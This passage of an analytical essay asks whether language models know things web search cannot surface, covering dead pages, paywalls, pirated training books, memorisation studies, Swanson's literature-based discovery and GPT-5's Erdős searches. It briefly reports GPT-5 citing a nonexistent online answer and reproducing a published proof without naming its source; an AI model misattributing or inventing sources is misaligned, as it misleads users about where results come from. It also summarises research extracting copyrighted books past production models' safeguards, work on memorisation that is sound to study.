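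The false beliefs in Malawi suggest that chatbots share a limit with search engines, since people who are certain about a fact have little reason to look it up with either. But people also reveal false beliefs while asking about other things, and a model can correct a mistaken assumption in a question, much as the researchers corrected the students directly. A search engine that matches pages to the words of a query may return pages that contain the same mistake.

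None of these studies measured the value of knowledge stored in a model. The nearest human equivalent is what the clinicians remembered, and searching removed most of the measured advantage of remembering more. This partly supports Altman's view that a system with good tools does not need to contain the facts itself. But everyone in the experiment had professional training, which they could use to choose search terms and make sense of the results.

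## Books, paywalled papers and other text that search does not surface

The Australian clinicians improved because someone had already put the evidence into a system they could search. The coverage premise is that people have also written down everything a model has stored, and that a searcher can reach it. This premise fails only for text in the training data that a searcher can't reach. To test it, we have to ask whether developers have probably trained models on each kind of text and whether a person with a search engine can read it.

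### Pages on the open web

Many useful pages are public and rank well in search results. Developers almost certainly train models on Wikipedia's article about diabetes, for example, but anyone who searches for diabetes will find it too.

Other public pages, such as an old forum thread or a council report with a useful table in its appendix, are effectively buried because few queries would bring them near the top of the results. Training data isn't ranked this way. Developers take much of their web text from Common Crawl, a free archive of copied web pages, and an unvisited page goes through training in the same way as a popular one unless a filter removes it first. The model may still retain little of the page, since models remember rarely mentioned facts poorly. Buried text is online, so the coverage premise strictly holds, but searchers may miss it, which is a problem for the discovery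 premise.

Web pages also disappear. Pew Research Center's *When Online Content Disappears* (2024) tested about a million pages that had existed at some point between 2013 and 2023. By October 2023, 38% of the pages from 2013 and 8% of those from 2023 no longer loaded. On Wikipedia, 54% of pages had at least one dead link in their references.

Some dead pages survive in archives. In *Gone but Not Forgotten*, the Internet Archive (2026) checked 5.4 million addresses from Pew's data against the Wayback Machine, its own store of old web pages. About 26% of the pages were dead, made up of 16% with a copy in the Wayback Machine and 10% without one. Of the oldest pages, from 2013, 38% were dead, made up of about 15% with a copy and nearly a quarter without one. Ordinary search results rarely include archived copies, so a searcher usually needs a page's old address to find one.

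A model may have been trained on pages that no longer exist. Pew took its general sample from Common Crawl, so developers had access to every dead page in that sample. An ordinary searcher can't find these pages, although someone with the technical skill could extract the same copies from Common Crawl. The percentages probably overstate the practical loss, because many dead pages will have repeated information that is still available elsewhere, and a model is unlikely to remember much from a page whose information appeared nowhere else.

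### Paywalls and print

About half of new research papers are available only to subscribers. The *OA Dashboard* from STM, a trade association of academic publishers, counts 4.2 million articles, reviews and conference papers in 2025. Publishers made 44% of them free to read immediately in their final form, and another 6% were free in some other way, such as an author's manuscript in a repository. STM's *Uptake of Open Access (OA)* puts the subscription-only share at 54% in 2024 and 70% in 2014, so a searcher is more likely to meet a paywall when looking for older work. Search engines usually show a paywalled paper's title and abstract, which give the main result but seldom enough detail to repeat the work.

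Google Books lets people search the text of scanned books, but for most books still in copyright it displays only a few lines around the search term. A searcher may learn that a book contains the answer and still have to buy or borrow the book to read it.

Developers have probably trained on some of this text. *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data* (Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss, 2025) tested OpenAI's models on 34 books from O'Reilly Media, a technical publisher that paywalls most of its text. Each model had to pick out a book's exact wording from among paraphrases. The scores measure how well the results separate books a model may have trained on from books it cannot have seen, where 50% is no separation and 100% is perfect separation. GPT-4o scored 82% on the paywalled text. The smaller GPT-4o Mini showed no knowledge of the books, and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo recognised free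 samples relatively better than paywalled passages. The evidence is indirect, and one of the three researchers, Tim O'Reilly, founded the publisher.

### What lawsuits revealed about books

Court records give more direct evidence. In 2024 three authors sued Anthropic for copying their books, and the *Order on Fair Use* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) describes how the company built its library. In early 2021 co-founder Ben Mann downloaded Books3, a pirated collection of 196,640 books. That June he downloaded at least five million copies from Library Genesis (LibGen), a much larger pirate library, and in July 2022 the company downloaded at least two million more from another, the Pirate Library Mirror.

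To obtain "all the books in the world", Anthropic recruited someone in February 2024 who had previously run partnerships for Google's effort to scan books. The company spent many millions of dollars on millions of print books, often second-hand. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. The company called this Project Panama and did not want people to know about it, according to an internal document quoted in *Inside an AI Start-Up's Plan to Scan and Dispose of Millions* (Price, 2026).

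Anthropic's engineers selected parts of the library to train each model and compared the results of using more, fewer or different books. The order describes two sets of scanned books, each used for a different model and each only a fraction of the total. Anthropic had become convinced that books were the most cost-effective way to build a leading model. According to the judge, it valued them for their good writing, but also for their "well-curated facts" and "well-organized analyses".

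The judge ruled that fair use, an exception to copyright, covered training on the books and scanning the copies Anthropic had bought, but not keeping a permanent library of pirated copies. Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement, and another judge gave it final approval in July 2026. It covers more than 482,000 books at about $3,000 each, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books* (2026). Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) notes that several people have appealed.

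Meta used pirated books too. It trained its first LLaMA model on Books3, a collection of more than 170,000 books, most of them less than 20 years old, according to an Atlantic article reproduced in the AI Incident Database. Court filings allege that Meta employees later downloaded books from pirate sites with Zuckerberg's approval, according to Slashdot's *How Anthropic Built Claude* (2026). The author Richard Kadrey and others sued, and in 2025 the court ruled for Meta.

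These records partly support the sceptic. Developers had no secret source of knowledge, because the printed books were for sale and anyone willing to break the law could have downloaded the pirated ones. But Zuckerberg's retort to Harris was about what anyone can find online, and an ordinary search does not return the full text of a book still in copyright.

Developers disclose little about their training data, so we would know much less without the lawsuits. Even in court, Anthropic resisted saying which books it had used. It handed over a spreadsheet showing the composition of its training data and then took it back. For most commercial models, we can therefore only infer that a particular text was in the training data, based on what the model can produce.

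### How much of a book a model can reproduce

A model does not necessarily remember a text it was trained on. The judge in the Anthropic case assumed, as the authors contended, that each model had memorised their books almost word for word. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) measured this kind of memorisation in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* and found it for a few books but not for most.

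They tested 14 open models on 200 books from Books3. For overlapping passages throughout each book, they gave the model 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50:

p = p(x₅₁ | x₁, …, x₅₀; θ) × p(x₅₂ | x₁, …, x₅₁; θ) × … × p(x₁₀₀ | x₁, …, x₉₉; θ)

This product is tiny unless the model gives every correct token a probability close to 100%. At 90% per token, the chance of getting all 50 right is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as memorised if the product was at least 0.1%. As a check, they ran the same test on books published after the models were trained. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, nothing came close to the threshold.

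Meta's Llama 3.1 70B memorised the most. By this measure it had stored about 96% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, 49% of *The Alchemist* and 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*. It had stored under 0.4% of Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*, and under 2% of most of the 200 books. The model generated a nearly exact copy of all 304 pages of *Harry Potter* when given only the first few words.

Models memorise more of famous books because other documents quote and copy them. But two other models of similar size, from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba, had memorised only about 4% and 6% of *The Alchemist*, so developers' training choices also matter. These figures are minimums, because longer prompts can draw out more text. When Cooper and colleagues gave Llama 800 tokens of *Beloved* at a time instead of 50, the share it could continue rose from 12.5% to nearly 80%.

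Commercial models have safeguards that are meant to stop them from reciting books. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, still recovered much of *Harry Potter* from three of the four they tested in 2025:

| Model | Share of the book recovered |
|---|---:|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% |

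The table can't be used to rank the models by memory, because Ahmed and colleagues used different settings for each. GPT-4.1 also refused to continue after the first chapter, so its score may reflect its safeguards more than what it had stored. Most attempts on other copyrighted books recovered 10% or less, although the researchers had mainly chosen books that Llama had memorised well. They recovered nothing from *The Duchess War*, a 2012 novel, or from a novel published after all four models' training had ended.

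Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) reported higher figures in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, but these have been harder to defend. They further trained three commercial models on some authors' books and reported that the models could then reproduce up to 85–90% of a book outside that training set. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, objected that this total includes matches as short as five words, such as "two cups on the table", which a model could produce by chance. The usual minimum is about 37 words. The prompts also contained detailed plot summaries that may have given away some of the wording.

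Cooper accepts that the longest passages, some of them hundreds of words long, are real evidence of memory, and these passages matter most for the coverage premise. Liu and colleagues searched for the longest passages from each book in two large collections of web text derived from Common Crawl, and about 61% were missing from both. The share fell considerably when the search ignored capitals and punctuation, but about 13% of passages over 150 words were still missing. Of the 81 books, 80 were in Books3 or LibGen, so the models had probably stored text from complete books, including some wording that is absent from much of the open web. Liu and colleagues also found that models memorised more from books with more ratings on Goodreads (a rank correlation of 0.70), though this result uses the five-word matches.

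The share of a book that a model can reproduce word for word understates how much of the book's content it knows. In one test, GPT-4.1 reproduced none of *A Game of Thrones* word for word, but the text it wrote had the right characters and followed some of the plot. Someone who asks a model about metallurgy needs the facts in a handbook rather than its exact wording. However, a model could recite a page about metallurgy and still fail to apply it to a cracked weld.

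Jia and Nagaraj (2025), in *Cloze Encounters*, came closer to testing knowledge of content by asking models to fill in missing names in passages from 12,916 books. They found that models did better on books in Books3. The advantage was larger for less popular books, presumably because models can learn about popular ones from reviews and quotations. Sag replies in *Piracy, Proxies, and Performance* that the reported gain of 21–23% is an artefact of the method and that filling in names is a very narrow measure of performance. Even if the effect is real, remembering a character's name is weak evidence that a model can use a technical book.

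### What search reaches and training does not

A searcher can also read things that no model has stored. Ahmed and colleagues were still testing their four commercial models in September 2025, though the models' training data ended between June 2024 and January 2025. By then GPT-4.1's stored knowledge was more than a year out of date, and only retrieval could supply information about an election or a product recall since its training data ended.

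Some information changes too quickly for training to capture. A model's training data may cover how a railway's timetable works, but not whether tonight's train is late. The same is true of current share prices, hospital waiting times and shop stock. Other records, such as credit reports, property records and specialist legal databases, are private but for sale. A person or company can subscribe to them, but a developer would usually need a licence to train a model on them.

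Website owners are also keeping more pages out of training data while leaving them open to search. They do this with robots.txt, a file that tells crawlers which pages they may visit. In August and September 2025, 10.6% of the million most popular websites fully blocked the crawler that OpenAI uses to collect training data, according to *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025). Among the top thousand sites, the share was 25.2%. The share of pages blocking Google's search crawler stayed about the same from 2023 to 2025.

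Reputable news sites restrict AI crawlers far more often than misinformation sites do, according to a comparison by Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao cited in *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026). This could make the stored knowledge of future models less reliable on current affairs. The effect may be modest, because robots.txt is a request that some crawlers ignore, a block does not remove copies that developers already have, and some publishers license their text to AI companies.

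In 2025, about 6% of the top million sites also blocked the crawlers that OpenAI and Anthropic use to fetch pages when a user asks a chatbot to look something up. A person with a browser can therefore open some pages that a search agent cannot.

### The university library

The sceptic can reply that a determined person can find paywalled papers and printed books at a university library. The library subscribes to many of the papers, has many of the books and can borrow others. Many universities let visitors read on site, and anyone can buy a second-hand textbook, as Anthropic did.

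The reply is strongest in the dispute over biological weapons, because someone prepared to spend months on an attack would not give up over a paywalled paper. The reply also weakens Amodei's claim that textbooks lack some of the necessary knowledge, because the text that developers are known to have added to their web data is largely books. Those books give some support to the claim that models know things a web search does not return, but they don't support the claim that models know things no book contains. A model might still work out an unpublished step by combining published ones, but that step would come from reasoning rather than from text that search misses.

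For everyday questions, the reply compares the model with a person who has a research library and a free afternoon, rather than a person with a browser. In the Michigan experiment, the library group took about three times as long over each search as the web group. Few people would make the trip to check one detail of a tax rule or a medicine, and many live nowhere near a research library. A model that had learned the detail from a book could help them even though the book was already available.

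How much a model adds here depends on which books it remembers. The best-remembered books in these experiments were mostly famous novels, which are also the easiest to buy or borrow. Specialised monographs are harder to find, so a model that remembered them would add more, but models are less likely to remember them well. The experiments tested few technical books, so they don't show how often a model can supply the contents of one that its user would otherwise have to know about and get from a library.

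## Knowing what to search for

Someone who needs a book can ask a library for it only if they know it exists. The coverage premise is about access, which means that a person could open a document if they tried. The discovery premise is about awareness, which means that they know about the document, or at least about the question it answers.

The chance that a person gets a piece of information from the web is roughly

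P(asks the question) × P(query finds the document, if they ask) × P(can open it, if they find it)

Suppose these chances are 50%, 50% and 90%, so the person succeeds 22.5% of the time. Making every document free to read would raise that to only 25%, while raising the chance of asking the question to 90% would raise it to 40.5%. Most of the search experiments described earlier could not measure the chance of asking the question, because researchers supplied the questions.

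### Why a query presupposes knowledge

People who know their question still have to put it into words that lead to the right document. *The Vocabulary Problem in Human-System Communication* (Furnas, Landauer and colleagues, 1987) examined which words people spontaneously choose for things in five subject areas. In every area, the probability that two people favoured the same term was below 0.20.

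Suppose a catalogue lists a report under a single term, and each word a searcher tries has an independent 20% chance of matching it. With three words, the chance that at least one matches is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, and with ten it is about 89%. An expert may think of ten terms, but a newcomer may know only one. The remedy in the 1987 paper was to list each item under many alternative names. Furnas and his co-authors report, in a passage quoted on Patrick Durusau's blog, that this made people three to five times as likely to succeed.

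Modern search engines match by meaning as well as by wording, so not knowing the right term is now a much smaller problem for everyday topics. The problem is harder to avoid when two technical fields have different names for the same idea. A language model can help because its training data includes many people's descriptions of the same things. A user can describe something in ordinary words, learn the technical term from the model and then search for it.

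Better matching doesn't help people who can't say what they need. In *ASK for Information Retrieval*, Belkin, Oddy and Brooks (1982) argued that this is the usual situation. People search because they notice they don't know enough to solve a problem, but they often can't specify what would fill the gap. Belkin and his co-authors called this an anomalous state of knowledge (ASK). Search systems of the time looked for the text most similar to the query. But there is little reason to expect a query from someone who lacks the knowledge to resemble a document by someone who has it.

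Belkin and his co-authors interviewed 35 people about the problems behind their searches and judged that ordinary matching suited only two of them, though they did not measure how many searches failed. They recommended a system that would ask about the person's problem and adjust its response over several exchanges. A conversation with a chatbot resembles this, but so does a series of web searches in which the person uses each page to choose the next query.

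### Undiscovered public knowledge

Sometimes nobody knows that there is a question to ask. Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, argued that useful knowledge can remain undiscovered even when all its parts are in print. Swanson and Smalheiser (1996), in *Undiscovered Public Knowledge*, blame specialisation. Scientists cope with a growing literature by dividing into specialties, but the number of possible connections between specialties grows much faster than the number of specialties itself. 100 specialties form 4,950 pairs, and 1,000 form 499,500.

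Swanson's best-known case concerns Raynaud's syndrome, in which cold causes the blood flow to a person's fingers or toes to shut down. *EpiphaNet*, a paper about a later discovery tool, describes how he proceeded:

1. He searched the medical literature on Raynaud's (C) and found a few reports that patients had unusually viscous blood and stiff red blood cells (B).
2. He searched the literature on those blood factors for articles whose titles did not mention Raynaud's. Some of them reported that dietary fish oil (A) made blood less viscous and red cells more flexible.
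3. He inferred that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's.

Swanson also examined the citations. He called two literatures noninteractive if neither cites the other and few or no other articles cite both. The articles on fish oil and on Raynaud's met this test, so perhaps no one had considered them together. He published the hypothesis in 1986.

*Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) reports a later double-blind trial at Albany Medical College, in which 32 patients took either fish oil or olive oil. After six weeks, the median time in the cold before an attack had risen from 31 to 47 minutes in the fish-oil group. Among patients with the primary form of the condition, which has no underlying disease, researchers could no longer induce an attack in 5 of 11 who took fish oil, compared with 1 of 9 who took olive oil. Patients with the secondary form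 did not benefit. In *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources* (1989), Swanson cited the trial as support for his method.

The trial was small, and few researchers followed it up. In *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships*, Wren (2004) found only five papers that mentioned both fish oil and Raynaud's. Three were about text mining, one was the Albany trial, and one found no significant effect in patients whose Raynaud's was part of another disease. Swanson had another success when he inferred from eleven indirect connections that a lack of magnesium might contribute to migraine. More than twelve research groups later reported supporting evidence, according to Swanson and Smalheiser.

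A search for Raynaud's treatments would not have turned up the link to fish oil, because no article had proposed fish oil as a treatment. A query naming both would have returned articles on each, but only someone who already had the idea would have typed it. Swanson did use a search system for each step, but he was the one who decided to follow blood viscosity from one literature into another.

A language model trained on both literatures could have stored both halves of the argument, and its user would not have needed to know that the fish-oil articles existed. But models are trained to predict text that people have written, and nobody had written the conclusion. The model would have had to infer it when someone asked about Raynaud's, picking fish oil from many candidates. When Wren ranked everything indirectly connected to Raynaud's by the number of shared connections, fish oil came 1,025th,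 and by his preferred measure it came 1,512th. *Enhancing the accuracy of knowledge discovery* describes a later program that used only records from before 1986 and ranked fish oil between 45th and 141st, depending on the settings.

Stored knowledge would therefore have removed the need to find the articles, but not the need to judge which connection was promising. We can't test this by asking a current model, because its training data probably includes accounts of Swanson's discovery. A fair test would need a model trained only on text from before 1986.

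### GPT-5 and the Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed thousands of problems, which another mathematician, Thomas Bloom, began collecting on a website in 2023. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, posted that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. Bloom called the post, which Weil later deleted, "a dramatic misrepresentation", because GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved the problems. "Open" on Bloom's site meant only that he did not know of a solution, as The Decoder explained.

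The mathematicians Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke describe their finds in a chapter of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025). Sellke was working for OpenAI at the time. For each problem listed as open, they gave GPT-5 a link to the problem's page or a screenshot and told it to search the internet for a solution. It located published solutions to ten problems and notable partial progress on ten others. Sawhney and Sellke found the references generally accurate and easy to check.

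Several of the finds involved the obstacles described above:

- **Too many places to look.** Problem 339 came from a paper of about 100 pages with roughly 700 citations. GPT-5 Pro, a stronger version of the model, found the solution on the first attempt.
- **Different vocabulary.** A 1984 paper solved problem 515 by proving a more general result about what mathematicians call subharmonic functions. It mentioned neither Erdős nor his problem.
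- **A missing step.** Problem 750 asks for a network in which any m points include nearly m/2 with no links between them. A 1982 paper had shown how to find nearly m points that split into two groups, with no links inside either group. The larger group must contain at least half of those points, which answers the question. GPT-5 supplied this step while searching.
- **A side comment.** A 1961 paper settled problem 1043 in a remark between two theorems, which even a published review of the paper had overlooked. Most of the work was in an earlier paper in German.

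These results came from a model with a search tool. In *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, the columnist Parmy Olson (2025) wrote that GPT-5 had "simply scraped answers off the internet". This fairly corrects Weil, but it understates how hard the answers were to find. Stored knowledge may help any search agent choose its queries. It probably helped GPT-5 do this, and also recognise a solution written in unfamiliar terms. Sawhney and Sellke did not compare GPT-5 with a model that knew less mathematics, so their results don't show how much its stored knowledge helped.

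Mathematicians valued the papers even though the solutions were not new. As a graduate student, Sawhney had worked on an Erdős problem that someone else had already solved, in a paper with the unhelpful title "On a problem of P. Erdős". He and Sellke wrote that mathematicians normally have to follow long chains of references or guess the right search phrase, but with GPT-5 they could just enter the statement of the problem. Bloom and the mathematician Terence Tao soon began posting failed AI searches on the site, as evidence that a problem probably had no published solution. In Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*, Andrew Sutherland of MIT said it was a mistake to call such a model "just a search engine", because one had pointed him to a result he needed to finish a proof.

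AI has since solved major open problems outright. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which Erdős had posed in 1946. In August OpenAI released solutions by its Astra model to ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, all with computer-checked proofs, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026). Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that the disproof of the unit distance conjecture used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics that no one had successfully applied to the problem. Knowing both branches must have helped, but the model also had to construct a difficult new argument, so the result doesn't show how much its stored knowledge contributed.

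### When a model supplies the missing name

Two other cases in the GPT-5 collection show more directly what a model can add before anyone searches. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, asked GPT-5 whether a certain set of functions had a property he needed. Within 22 seconds it gave him a proof that used the Kolmogorov–Riesz lemma, which he had not heard of. He then confirmed online that the lemma existed. It was already on the web, but he had had no reason to search for its name. He estimated that GPT-5 had saved him between one and three hours.

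Nikita Zhivotovskiy gave GPT-5 a theorem that he and his colleagues had proved but not yet published, and asked for similar results in other areas. GPT-5 linked the theorem to work on decisions with competing goals, where a paper from 2000 had studied essentially the same idea under the name "approximate Pareto sets". Zhivotovskiy's team used the connection to extend their theorem. He wrote that they would otherwise have needed to ask several experts and get lucky. This resembles Swanson's method, except that here the model suggested which literature to connect.

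A model can also give its user the contents of a paper without mentioning the paper. Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked GPT-5 a question about error-correcting codes that had interested them for years. After several wrong arguments, one of which cited a nonexistent online answer, it produced an elegant and correct proof. They later learned that Noga Alon had published the same proof nearly three years earlier. The chapter's editors concluded that GPT-5 had apparently reproduced it without giving the source, though it could have derived the proof independently. When they asked GPT-5 Pro in a new session whether it knew anything about the question, it named Alon's paper.

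### Experts, forums and repeated searching

Sceptics can reply that determined people can find most of the same results without a model. Sawhney told Scientific American that before he used ChatGPT, he looked for solutions on Google and found them "eventually, with enough searching". The computer scientist Scott Aaronson credited GPT-5 with a key step in a proof, but wrote in *The QMA Singularity* that he and his co-author could almost certainly have found it themselves in a week or two of trying ideas and searching the literature. Gowers also expected he would have found his results before long.

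Other people can also make a searcher aware of what to look for. At Christmas 2025, two AI enthusiasts, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, announced on Bloom's site that a model had solved problem 333. According to Quanta Magazine, another user pointed out within hours that Erdős had resolved it himself in a 1977 paper. *Problems of Information Retrieval* argues that the most important service a librarian or other intermediary provides is often helping people clarify their problem, which requires knowledge of the subject.

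The ten finds show that these methods can fail even for experts. Sawhney and Sellke say that an "open" label on the site roughly means that at least one professional mathematician had searched the internet for a solution without success. Some of the solutions had gone unnoticed for decades, and users had discussed problem 339 on the site's forum before GPT-5 found its solution. But the ten all came from problems on which ordinary searching had already failed, so they don't show how often it fails in general. The site still listed 685 problems as open at the end of October 2025.

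The reply is weaker for someone entering an unfamiliar field. Aaronson could have used his week or two well because he already knew what similar proofs looked like and which literature to search. A newcomer can learn some of the vocabulary from the first few pages they read, then search again with better terms. This works well when they can describe what they see. For example, someone whose steel bolts rust wherever they touch a copper pipe can search for exactly that and soon find the term "galvanic corrosion".

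Repeated searching helps much less when the newcomer doesn't know there is a question to ask. In England, landlords must place most tenants' deposits in an approved protection scheme. A first-time landlord who has never heard of this rule has no reason to look it up, and may not think to ask a forum or a lawyer either. If the landlord asks a model to draft a letter requesting the deposit, the reply can include the rule even though the landlord didn't ask about it. A web page with a sample letter might include it too, but the landlord would have to choose a page that does.

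Models do not always provide the information a newcomer needs. Price, who studied some mathematics before dropping out of college, told Quanta Magazine that he doesn't understand enough to verify the solutions he gets from models. He and Barreto had a proof for problem 333 but did not know about the 1977 paper until someone else told them. Barreto said it was the second time he had made that mistake, and asked the site's users to search the literature harder.

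## The cost of judging sources and reconciling conflicts

A searcher who asks the right question may find ten relevant pages and still not know which to believe. The use premise is that judging and combining these pages takes little effort. If that is wrong, a model could help people a great deal by doing this work for them, even when every fact it uses is easy to find.

### What each step costs

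A person doing research on the web writes a query, scans the results, opens a page, reads it, judges whether to trust it, compares it with other pages and combines them into an answer. Some of these steps take time once per question, and others take time for every page. For n pages, the total is roughly

time = query + scan + n × (open + read + judge) + compare + combine

Pirolli and Card (1999), in *Information foraging*, explained how people spend this time by adapting ecologists' models of animals looking for food. In their theory, people try to gain as much useful information per minute as they can. If G is the value of what they find, the rate is

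R = G / (time finding pages + time reading them)

People judge a page in advance by its "scent", cues such as its title and the short extract in the search results. They leave a site once they could gain more per minute elsewhere, and they ignore pages that would lower their average. Suppose good pages are worth 10 points each and take three minutes to find and two to read, so the searcher gains 2 points per minute. The searcher should skip a page worth 3 points that takes two minutes to read, even if it is already on the screen, because it yields only 1.5 points per minute.

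Checking who wrote a page does badly by this measure because it takes time and usually adds nothing about the subject. It lowers the risk of error, but a searcher who skips it may never find out that it mattered. Scent doesn't help much either, since a title shows what a page is about but not whether the page is right.

Few experiments time the steps separately. Whole searches took about 7 minutes in the Michigan experiment and 13 for McKibbon and Fridsma's physicians. Systematic reviews, in which researchers try to find and assess every study of a question, usually take a team many months, and often more than a year.

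### How people judge an unfamiliar website

Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew of Stanford University watched 10 historians, 10 professional fact-checkers and 25 Stanford students evaluate information online. They chose groups they expected to be good at it, according to Stanford University's *Stanford scholars observe 'experts' to see how they evaluate the credibility* (2017).

In one task, participants compared articles about bullying on two websites. One belonged to the American Academy of Pediatrics, the world's largest professional organisation of paediatricians, and the other to the American College of Pediatricians, a much smaller advocacy group that describes homosexuality as a harmful lifestyle choice. The fact-checkers easily identified the smaller group's position. Historians largely considered both sites reliable, and most students thought the smaller group's site was more reliable.

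The historians and students mostly stayed on the original website, where a professional logo or a long list of references often misled them. The fact-checkers did what Wineburg and McGrew call lateral reading. After a quick look at the page, they opened new tabs to find out what other sources had written about the organisation. They also examined the search results before choosing one, instead of clicking the first.

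The American College of Pediatricians objects in its *Commentary on a Stanford University Study* (2023) that the fact-checkers checked opinions rather than facts, because they relied on the College's reputation instead of reading its statement and references. The College also repeats figures from the study, in which participants had up to five minutes for each article. Some fact-checkers left the page after 8 seconds, and most had decided within two minutes, while the historians spent almost three times as long on the page as the fact-checkers. 80% of the students and half of the historians rated the College's statement at least as trustworthy as the Academy's.

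The objection has some force. A group with a bad reputation can still be right about bullying, and the researchers' own view of the two groups determined which answers counted as correct. But few readers could check a list of medical references in five minutes. The fact-checkers also did better on a question with a definite answer, which was who had paid the legal fees of students suing California over teachers' job protections. (It was a Silicon Valley entrepreneur.)

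*The Challenge That's Bigger Than Fake News* (McGrew, Ortega and colleagues, 2017) reports a similar result from a larger test. The researchers sent 58 college students and 95 advanced high school students to an article arguing that higher pay for fast-food workers would raise prices and unemployment. The website described its parent organisation as a non-profit research institute, but a search for the institute's name would have shown that a public relations firm representing the restaurant industry ran it. Although the students could consult any online source, only 6% of the college students and 9% of the high school students found out who was behind the site.

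A professional fact-checker may need only a couple of minutes to judge a source. Other people can take longer and do worse, including historians, who evaluate documents for a living.

People can learn to judge sources better. *It doesn't take long to learn how to spot misinformation online* (Andrews, 2022) describes a trial with about 500 high school students, half of whom had six 50-minute lessons based on what fact-checkers do. By the end of the semester, these students had doubled their scores on a test of spotting dubious websites, but they still earned half of the possible points.

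*Improving college students' fact-checking strategies through lateral reading instruction* (Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues, 2021) compared 136 first-year students who learned lateral reading in a civics course with 94 who took the usual version of the course from the same instructors. The students taught lateral reading were more likely to use it and to judge sources correctly. The final test came only weeks after the lessons, so the gains may not have lasted.

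Some of the difficulty in judging sources comes from a lack of motivation rather than skill. In *Lateral reading and monetary incentives to spot disinformation about science*, researchers offered members of the public money for accurate judgements. The payments helped even when people had to evaluate claims based on technical reports.

### When searching makes a false story more convincing

Social media companies, civil society organisations and government agencies have encouraged people to search online when they doubt a news story. In *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) tested this advice in five experiments in the United States. Participants rated popular articles as true, as false or misleading, or as impossible to determine. Professional fact-checkers rated the same articles, and the researchers treated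 the fact-checkers' most common verdict as correct.

In the first experiment, 3,006 people rated articles less than 48 hours old, and the researchers encouraged a randomly chosen group to search online first. In the next three, people rated an article, searched, and then rated it again. The fifth again used separate groups and recorded the search results that people saw. The table gives the change in the share of ratings that were "true", in percentage points:

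| Experiment | False articles | True articles |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1. Separate groups, new articles | +5.7 | +7.2 |
| 2. Same people before and after searching | +7.1 | +2.1 (not significant) |
| 3. As 2, but 3–6 months after publication | +6.6 | +4.7 |
| 4. As 2, with articles about COVID-19 | +6.7 | +3.0 (not significant) |
| 5. Separate groups, searches recorded | +10.7 | +15.0 |

Searching made people more likely to believe false articles in all five experiments. The effects were small, between 0.12 and 0.21 standard deviations, but opposite to the one the advice is meant to have. In the second experiment, 17.6% of the people who had correctly rated an article as false changed their answer to "true" after searching. Only 5.8% of those who had wrongly rated it as true changed their answer to "false". Nobody in that experiment rated an article twice without searching, so some of these changes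 could have happened without a search. That doesn't apply to the first and fifth experiments, which compared separate groups.

Searching also raised belief in true articles, so it may have made people more trusting in general rather than worse at telling true from false. A judgement counts as correct here if the person accepts a true article or doesn't accept a false one. If half of the articles someone reads are true, searching would make their judgements about 2 points more accurate by the fifth experiment's figures, but 2.5 points less accurate by the second's.

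Aslett and colleagues attribute the effect on false articles to data voids, topics on which a search engine finds little except unreliable pages. In the fifth experiment, searching raised belief in false articles among people whose results included at least 10% unreliable news sites, but made no difference among people who saw only very reliable ones. This comparison is weaker evidence than the main result, because the researchers did not assign people to good or bad search results.

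Across all the false articles, 77% of the queries that copied the headline or web address returned an unreliable site, compared with 21% of other queries. For example, one article warned that lockdowns and vaccine mandates could cause an "engineered famine". Of the queries that included "engineered famine", 63% returned at least one unreliable site, but none of the queries with "famine" alone did. Someone new to a topic often has to take search terms from the first page they read, which is risky if that page is wrong.

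Searching does not always have this effect. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people rated the credibility of misleading videos before and after searching for information about them. The average rating of the content fell from 2.2 to 1.9. The low first rating suggests that many people already doubted the videos, so searching may have confirmed their doubts rather than corrected a false belief.

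### Five sources and twenty facts

Aslett and colleagues note that low-quality news sites often reuse each other's stories, so a searcher can find several pages that seem to confirm one another. The arithmetic of majorities shows why this matters. Suppose five sources each have a 70% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, and their errors are independent. The chance that at least three of them are right is

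10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84

If all five pages copied the same original, they are right or wrong together, and the majority answer is still only 70% reliable. Three copies are enough, because three sources that always agree form a majority of the five. A searcher who counts pages without checking their sources could think the answer is 84% reliable when it is only 70%.

Suppose a task needs 20 such facts, and one wrong fact spoils the result. If each is 84% reliable, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.84²⁰, or about 3%. If each is 95% reliable, the chance is about 36%. At the Michigan web group's 66% accuracy, it would be about one in 4,000, and the searching would take two hours and twenty minutes.

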